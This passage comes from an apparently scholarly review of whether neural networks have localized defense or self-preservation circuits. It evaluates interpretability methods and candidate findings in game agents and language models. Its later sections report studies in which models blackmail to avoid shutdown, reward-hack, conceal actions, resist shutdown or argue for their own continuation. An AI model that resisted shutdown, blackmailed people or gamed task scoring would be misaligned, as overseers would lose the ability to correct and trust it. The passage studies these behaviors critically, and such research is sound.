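Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that a unique explanation is unnecessary if the explanations found allow researchers to predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to disable a defensive response, but not for someone asking whether the response has a dedicated mechanism. They also consider preferring the smallest circuit, but in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation, and one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. Their networks were also far simpler than a language model. When they trained a network on several tasks at once, the number of explanations fell as tasks were added, up to about four. A language model uses the same weights for many more tasks, so its parts may be less interchangeable, but nobody can check every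 circuit in a network of that size.

The revised dispositional reading is easier to reconcile with this result, because it requires only organization that several threats and responses share. Many overlapping circuits could each describe part of that organization.

### Mappings that fit any network

Researchers looking for a distributed defense circuit might start with a diagram in which a common internal state connects threats to responses. They relate the diagram to the network with an *alignment map*, a function that converts the network's activations into the diagram's variables and back. They use the map to copy the state's value from a run with a threat into a run without one, then check whether the network responds as the diagram predicts. This extends patching to patterns across many units. If the map is linear, each variable corresponds to one or more directions in activation space.

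Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test is uninformative if the map can be any function, because any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumption is that the activations preserve enough information to distinguish every input. A sufficiently complex map can then recover the input, compute the algorithm's output, and write back activations that produce it, so the researcher credits the network with computation done by the map.

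"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" reports a test on language models whose weights were still random. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The models could not do this, but with a flexible enough map between their activations and the variables of an algorithm that can, they matched the algorithm 100 percent of the time. A similar map could appear to find a defense circuit in a network that had never learned anything.

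One reply is to allow only linear maps, to which the proof does not apply. Sutter and colleagues object that networks may store some information nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that researchers had found nonlinear storage in small networks, but knew of no case where a pretrained large language model stored a variable that affects its behavior this way. It is therefore sensible to start with a linear search.

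*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even some linear maps link unrelated features to imitate the variable that a researcher is looking for. In one of its tasks, a more flexible type of map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. A map could similarly combine a feature for administrators with one for file operations, and a researcher could mistake the result for a threat state. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every corresponding intervention, the agreement may not show where the network represents each variable.

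A useful check is to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network. If the same kind of map finds a threat state there too, the result isn't evidence of anything the network learned. Sutter and colleagues found that the maps needed for a perfect match became simpler during training, so a difference between the trained and untrained networks is informative. Che and Li's tests also reduce the risk of inventing a mechanism, because they fix the feature, its location and the method of writing to it before testing new inputs.

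### What a failed search would show

If researchers ablate every unit one at a time and the defensive behavior persists, they have ruled out a mechanism like A's but not one like B's or C's. The mechanism might also involve more positions in the text than they tested. In an example from Che and Li, ablating a direction for refusing instructions at one layer and token lowered refusals by 6 percentage points, while ablating it at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

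A feature can fail to carry the relevant information even at a location where that information is present. Che and Li asked Gemma questions that referred to the same subject by either a common name or a rare one, and accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole residual stream at one token from the common-name run into the rare-name run recovered nearly all of that gain. Copying only a published feature for familiar subjects recovered none of it.

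A negative result is more informative if the same methods succeed in a case where they should. Che and Li also used the refusal direction for this check. Setting it to a natural value raised refusals by 29 points, so their weak results for other features were not due to a method incapable of detecting any effect. Researchers searching for a defense circuit could similarly train a network with a known defensive mechanism and check that their methods find it. They should also report how large an effect their experiment could have missed.

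Researchers may search units, directions and groups, repeat the search after removing the most important parts, and find only small effects everywhere. If the behavior is still reliable, a distributed mechanism becomes the best explanation. A failed search cannot show that the behavior has no mechanism, because something in the weights must produce it. It also cannot show that the network has no survival circuit, unless survival circuits are localizable by definition.

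### Training networks to be localized

Developers could try to build networks whose mechanisms are easier to find, rather than search finished ones. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) identifies the main obstacle as *superposition*, in which a network learns to represent more features than it has units, so each unit helps represent several unrelated features. A defensive mechanism in such a network would share its units with other functions even if it had its own direction in activation space.

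One remedy is Brain-Inspired Modular Training, in which developers assign each unit a position and penalize long connections during training, so that units that work together tend to end up close to each other. Seet and colleagues report that this made networks more modular and easier to interpret with a slight loss of performance, but only on small tasks. The positions are also arbitrary labels, unlike the positions of neurons in a brain. Seet and colleagues propose going further and building hardware that limits how much information its parts can exchange, with each part doing more complex work, but they present no language model that runs on it.

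Barez and colleagues list other methods that reward a network for using few features, few nonzero weights or few attention connections. These methods encourage simpler structure in general but don't require defense to have its own pathway, so the network could end up with a compact set of units that serves both defense and other functions. A developer who wanted a dedicated pathway would have to train for it separately, then use removal and rescue to check that the network had not also learned a second route.

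## What has been found in trained networks

Researchers have looked inside networks that dodge hazards in games, write in a frightened tone, or choose whether to accept a shutdown. Only one study claims to have found a self-preservation circuit, and its evidence is among the weakest. The others found parts that a defense circuit might use, such as a detector for one kind of hazard.

We can ask the same five questions about each candidate:

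- Does it respond to threats to the system itself?
- Does it drive several responses?
- Is it localized, either in a few units or in a direction?
- Is it dedicated to defense?
- Did the researchers test it at values that ordinary inputs produce, where the effects of steering can disappear?

### Hazards in games

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020) examines a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava can end the attempt. The game generates each level at random, so the network has to recognize hazards in new places. It processes one image at a time, with no memory of earlier ones. From each image, it calculates a probability for every possible move and estimates its chance of reaching the coin.

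The researchers measured how much the activations in one layer raised or lowered that estimate, then grouped them into directions. One direction picked out buzzsaws and another picked out enemies moving left. They edited the weights so that one of these directions no longer affected the next layer, and tested each edited network on 10,000 levels. The table shows the share of levels each network failed because of each hazard.

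| Network | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Each edit mainly affected its own hazard. The second edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, possibly because enemies can turn around. The edits had no measurable effect on the network's other abilities, so each direction seems dedicated to detecting one hazard.

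However, the network had other ways to detect buzzsaws. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original network failed 32.2 percent of levels because of them. Removing the direction caused only about two fifths as many failures. Repeating the edit raised this to about half, but the researchers could not go further without harming other abilities. They had found a localized part of the mechanism, and the rest could be a compact backup or a distributed one.

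Hitting a buzzsaw harms the character but not the network, which only misses the coin, the one thing its training rewarded. Even if we treat the character as the system, the two hazards have separate detectors, like the robot with separate routines for cats and hawks. Both hazards usually lower the estimated chance of success, so this estimate could be a common internal state. However, when the network once misclassified its own crouching character as a buzzsaw, the estimate fell from 94 to 85 percent for a single step and the character's behavior did not change. A network without memory also cannot keep a defensive state active after the hazard disappears from view.

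Hilton and colleagues also found that more varied training made networks easier to interpret. Two researchers judged between 4 and 53 percent of features to be interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels, compared with 70 to 96 percent in networks trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and the researchers call their explanation "highly unproven". If it is right, investigators' ability to pick out a hazard detector depends partly on how many different situations the network's training included.

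Later studies of game-playing networks have not found a more complete defense circuit. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) describes a feature that seems to represent threats involving rooks. The feature is active whether the threat is to black or to white. The researchers say they cherry-picked their examples.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a network that plays a war game in which each player must find the opponent's general. The network's representations were largely distributed, and most of its attention heads had no clear function. Many heads also seemed to change function when the situation changed, for example at first contact with an enemy. This resembles Burnston's account, in which a part's contribution depends on context.

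One attention head seemed to track where the opposing general might be. In the game the researchers illustrate, its attention covered a broad band of the map at first, narrowed to about a third after contact, and later concentrated on one area. The head could be part of a system for locating threats, but its attention pattern does not show how it affects the network's moves. Locating the general is also as useful for attack as for defense.

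### A "self-preservation circuit" that drives one action

Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, reports a "self-preservation circuit" in a much smaller network. The network chooses moves for Frog, who crosses a landscape with Toad in a simple game. Rough ground drains their energy, and a character with none left is stuck until it catches a fly or the other helps. Frog can hop one space, jump for a fly, leap five spaces or help Toad.

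A program labeled about six million game states with an approximately optimal move, and Wyrick trained the network to reproduce these labels rather than letting it play. The network Wyrick examines most closely has two middle layers of 17 units each and chose the labeled move in 92 percent of test cases.

Four units in the first layer were more active when either character was in distress. All four have positive connections to one unit in the second layer, which has a strong positive connection to leaping and negative connections to the other three moves. Wyrick calls this pathway a self-preservation circuit because leaping carries Frog over rough ground and avoids further energy loss.

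The pathway is compact, but it also responds to Toad's distress. The second-layer unit had an average activation of 0.0007 when neither character was in distress, 0.0039 when Frog was, 0.0027 when Toad was, and 0.0102 when both were. Wyrick acknowledges that the pathway does not distinguish self from other, and interprets the first-layer units as counterparts of mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal acts and when it sees another animal act. The response to Toad's distress makes the name "self-preservation" hard to justify. Frog can also help Toad, but this pathway makes Frog leap ahead when Toad is in trouble.

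The unit's influence may be small too. Its weight is 9.6 toward leaping and averages −3.8 toward the other moves. At the average activation for two characters in distress, these weights would raise the odds of leaping over a typical alternative by only about 15 percent. The unit may be much more active than average in some game states, but leaping was also the move the network got wrong most often.

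Wyrick identified the pathway from its weights and average activations. To test it, an experimenter would have to silence the second-layer unit and check whether Frog leaps less often when in distress. Even if the test succeeded, the pathway would be far from a defense circuit, because it drives one action rather than coordinating several responses. The game's "distress" also has no consequences for the network, which learned from labeled examples, not from losing energy.

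### Fear on instruction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked for the mechanisms behind emotional writing in Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with 28 layers. They wrote 480 short descriptions of everyday events, such as a manager's response to a report, without words that name emotions. They instructed the model to reply to each in anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust.

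For each event, the researchers subtracted the average activation across the six emotions from the activation for each emotion. This removed most of what the replies shared because of the event. They then averaged each emotion's differences over all the events to get a direction for that emotion, and ranked the units in each layer by how much they contributed to it.

Zeroing the two to four highest-ranked units in every layer (56 to 112 units in total) sharply reduced the emotion score. Zeroing up to 128 units per layer added little, and zeroing random units had almost no effect. Attention heads showed a similar pattern, with the score falling steeply after the first few and then levelling off.

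The plateau suggests that a few units account for most of what units of this kind contribute, but it doesn't show that the emotion depends mainly on those few. Suppose an emotion score of 10 consists of 4 points from a few strong units, 1 point from a hundred weak ones and 5 points from attention heads. Removing the strong units lowers the score to 6, and then removing the weak ones lowers it only to 5. The curve flattens even though the attention heads still contribute half of the original score.

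The method also guarantees part of the result. The emotion score measures how far the activations point along the emotion direction, and the researchers chose the units because they push activations that way, so removing them should lower the score more than removing random ones. The informative finding is that a few units account for most of the drop. The score is also measured inside the network, so we can't tell from it whether the replies would have sounded less fearful.

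Wang and colleagues tested the written replies in a different experiment. They combined selected units and heads from all the layers into a circuit for each emotion. They then removed the instruction to express an emotion and added the average activation difference for that emotion to the circuit. The replies expressed the intended emotion 99.65 percent of the time, compared with 91.22 percent for ordinary steering. For fear, the circuit succeeded every time. The added differences came from the model's own activity during emotional replies, so their size was more natural than an arbitrarily chosen one. The experiment shows that the circuit is sufficient to produce emotional writing, but it doesn't show that the model needs the circuit to do so.

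The circuits for different emotions overlapped by only about 6 percent on average in their units, but by about 45 percent in their attention heads. The units therefore look specialized for particular emotions, though they could also serve functions unrelated to emotion, which comparing emotions with each other cannot show.

Two earlier studies cited by Wang and colleagues seem to support a more distributed picture. Lee and colleagues silenced supposed emotion neurons and, according to Wang and colleagues, found inconsistent or trivial changes that suggest redundancy. Tak and colleagues intervened on one layer at a time and found unstable effects, which could mean that emotions depend on many layers together. Both studies examined how models recognize emotions in text, so they do not directly contradict a result about producing emotional text.

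*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) describes the same two studies very differently. According to Zhou, removing the neurons Lee and colleagues selected does impair emotion prediction, and Tak and colleagues traced emotion recognition to attention components in the middle layers. This disagreement is a good reason not to treat either study as settled evidence for redundancy or localization.

Even if the fear circuit is localized, it is not a defense circuit. The experiment instructs the model to write fearfully, which does not threaten the model, and measures the tone of at most two sentences.

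### "Afraid" and "desperate" in Claude

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that came closer to examining a response to danger. They chose 171 emotions, including "afraid" and "desperate", and had the model write stories about characters who felt them. They then extracted a direction for each emotion from the activations these stories produced.

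In one test, a model could use blackmail to try to prevent its own shutdown. Steering it along a direction for "desperate" made blackmail more likely. A direction for an emotion can therefore influence behavior that would protect the model from shutdown if the blackmail succeeded.

It is less clear that the direction responds specifically to threats to the system. As Peiris (2026) explains in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, the same directions become active whether the emotion fits the situation of a fictional character, the user or the model. This suggests that they represent a general concept of fear or desperation. An animal's defense circuit can also respond to danger facing others. For example, the odor of frightened companions warns a rat of a danger that may reach it too, because it is in the same place. Danger to a fictional character, however, need not pose any risk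 to the model reading the story.

The study also found no evidence of a persistent emotional state. The directions track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, so they lack persistence, one of the features Anderson and Adolphs expect of a central state. An earlier threat can still affect later behavior, because a language model can use attention to retrieve information about the threat each time it produces a word, without keeping a defensive state active in between.

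Peiris proposes that the directions might partly reflect how the model represents situations, such as having few options left or being watched, and may not represent emotions at all. People describe situations in emotional language, so a method based on stories about emotions would pick up both situations and emotions. On this view, the "desperate" direction becomes active because the model represents an agent as running out of options.

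Peiris bases the argument partly on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. When that model kept failing at a task, the "desperate" direction became more active. It became less active once the model found a way forward, even if that was *reward hacking* (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). In other tests, steering toward positive emotions increased destructive actions, while steering toward negative ones reduced them. Steering toward careful personality traits, such as perfectionism, also reduced them. Peiris thinks that differences between situations explain these mixed results better than emotions do.

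Peiris also points out that steering Sonnet 4.5 toward "desperate" increased reward hacking without making the text sound desperate. Steering it away from "calm" also increased reward hacking, but made the text visibly agitated. A lack of emotional language is weak evidence against an internal emotional state, because such a state can affect what a system does without affecting how it describes itself. LeDoux's survival circuits likewise do not depend on what an animal feels or expresses.

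A representation of being in danger with few ways out could detect threats for a survival circuit, whether or not "fear" is the right name for the direction. Peiris's hypothesis matters more for localization, because if the emotion directions capture only part of a richer representation, removing them might leave most of the mechanism intact. Anthropic had used other methods to report on episodes in which the model concealed what it had done, and Peiris suggests measuring the emotion directions during those episodes. If they were inactive while features for concealment were active, at least some important behavior would depend on something other than those directions.

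Much simpler models have similar directions. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering toward "desperate" had the expected internal effect in all nine models tested, the smallest of which was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. The size of the effect varied greatly between models, but most of this variation reflected the general geometry of their activations.

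Researchers can now extract directions for almost any concept. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) did so for 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, such as honesty and deception. They gave a language model a one-sentence description of each pair and had it write matching stories, for about 48 cents per pair. The resulting directions worked for detecting the concepts in ordinary text and for steering models toward them. Finding a direction for fear is therefore weak evidence of a defense circuit, since models also have directions for formality and overclaiming.

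### Fear without a threat to the model

A direction for fear could still act as a common internal state if it changed decisions outside emotional writing. Zhou tested this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images as well as text. The model was shown photographs of buildings after an earthquake and asked to mark each one green, yellow or red, with red meaning unsafe. Without steering, it marked only ten of the 37 unsafe buildings red, and none of the 28 others.

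Zhou extracted a fear direction from emotional photographs that showed no structural damage. Adding this direction while the model assessed buildings raised the number of unsafe ones it marked red from 10 to 28. When the direction was subtracted, the model marked no buildings red. Neither a random direction of the same size nor a happiness direction had a significant effect.

Steering made the model more willing to report danger but no better at detecting it. Judging from Zhou's figures, the model also gave red marks to ten of the 28 other buildings. Zhou separates the two effects with signal detection theory, which measures an observer's ability to tell danger from safety separately from how much evidence the observer needs before reporting danger. Steering greatly lowered the evidence the model needed and slightly worsened its ability to tell the buildings apart.

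This resembles one effect of a defensive state, since fear can make people more cautious about matters unrelated to what frightened them. Zhou also found a small set of neurons that the model needed to recognize emotions, but these neurons carried none of the effect on building assessments. An experimenter who silenced them and saw emotion recognition fail might think they had found the model's fear mechanism, even though the direction that affects caution lay elsewhere.

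The buildings were no danger to the model, and Zhou produced the effect by steering. The experiment therefore does not show whether a frightening input would activate the direction strongly enough to make the model cautious without steering.

### Models that resist shutdown

Some language models resist shutdown, but *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) judges the evidence for self-preservation to be weak. It reviews a study by Lynch and colleagues in which 16 models faced acute crises where they could keep pursuing their goal only by taking a harmful action. Models sometimes justified resistance by their value to the organization, not by any interest of their own, so they might have been solving the problem that the scenario gave them.

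Developers can also train models to defend their continued operation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on examples that treat continued operation as worth preserving. In later conversations about shutdown, replacement, migration, lockout and deactivation, these models argued for continuing. One model, acting as a university help-desk assistant during an account migration, scored 8 out of 10 for self-preserving behavior, although it neither refused nor deceived anyone.

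This is evidence of a tendency that covers several threats, but the evidence is behavioral and the models responded mainly with arguments. Researchers could still use such models as known cases to check their search methods.

In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Davaripour (2026) changed the activations of a small language model while it made choices about shutdown. Each scenario offered two answers, labeled A and B, and in the shutdown scenarios one answer let a process keep running while the other accepted that it would stop. Half of these shutdown scenarios concerned the model's own process and half concerned another process. Davaripour presented every scenario twice, once with the answers in each order.

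To find a direction, Davaripour calculated which small change to the activations in one layer would most increase the model's preference for continuing, then averaged the result over 24 training scenarios. A separate classifier decided whether each new scenario involved a shutdown. If it did and the model preferred to continue, the procedure pushed the activations the opposite way, toward stopping. It tried five strengths and kept the weakest that changed the answer without making the model much less likely to choose either A or B.

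Among the shutdown scenarios that the classifier had recognized, the procedure changed only 2 of 39 eligible answers in the first test set and 2 of 84 in the second. In all four cases, the model had already chosen to stop when it saw the same answers in the opposite order, so steering may have changed a choice that was already unstable. All four concerned the model's own shutdown, which might otherwise suggest a specific response to threats to the system.

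Without steering, the model preferred continuing less often when the shutdown concerned its own process than when it concerned another. In the second test set, it preferred continuing in 33 of the 68 recognized presentations about its own shutdown (49 percent) and in 51 of the 76 about another process (67 percent). The first test set showed a smaller difference in the same direction. A general preference for keeping processes running would explain this better than self-defense would. Davaripour also cautions that the answers do not demonstrate a motive for self-preservation.

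Steering changed no answers on unrelated tasks, but this is weak evidence that the direction is dedicated to shutdown. The procedure steered a task only if the classifier mistook it for a shutdown scenario, and even then it kept only changes that met its conditions. To test whether the direction is dedicated to shutdown, an experimenter would have to apply the same steering to every task.

The small effect does not rule out a shutdown mechanism either. Davaripour intervened at one layer and one position in the text. In Che and Li's example, even a direction with a large effect on refusals had only a small effect when the intervention was limited in this way. The mechanism might also involve several directions. Davaripour suggests looking for separate directions for the model's own shutdown and the shutdown of other processes.

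### Verdicts on the candidates

The table applies the five questions to each candidate. "Not shown" means that the evidence leaves the answer open.

| Candidate | Threats to the system itself? | Several responses? | Localized? | Dedicated? | Tested at natural values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw direction in CoinRun (Hilton and colleagues) | Only to its character | Not shown | Partly, since other routes remain | Apparently, to buzzsaws | Not shown; removal only |
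| "Self-preservation circuit" (Wyrick) | No, it also responds to Toad's distress | No, it drives leaping | Apparently, but only from weights and activations | Not shown | No |
| Fear circuit in Llama 3.2 (Wang and colleagues) | No, it responds to an instruction | No, only the tone of writing | Partly, in a few units and heads per layer | Units mostly separate from other emotions; heads shared | Partly, when adding fear |
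| "Afraid" and "desperate" directions in Claude (Sofroniew and colleagues) | Not specifically | Yes for "desperate", including blackmail and reward hacking | In directions, perhaps incompletely | No | Not shown; steering |
| Fear direction in Qwen2.5-VL (Zhou) | No, the danger is to buildings | Not shown | In a direction, not in a few neurons | No | Not shown; steering |
| Shutdown direction in Qwen3.5 (Davaripour) | Not specifically | No, only one choice | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown; steering |
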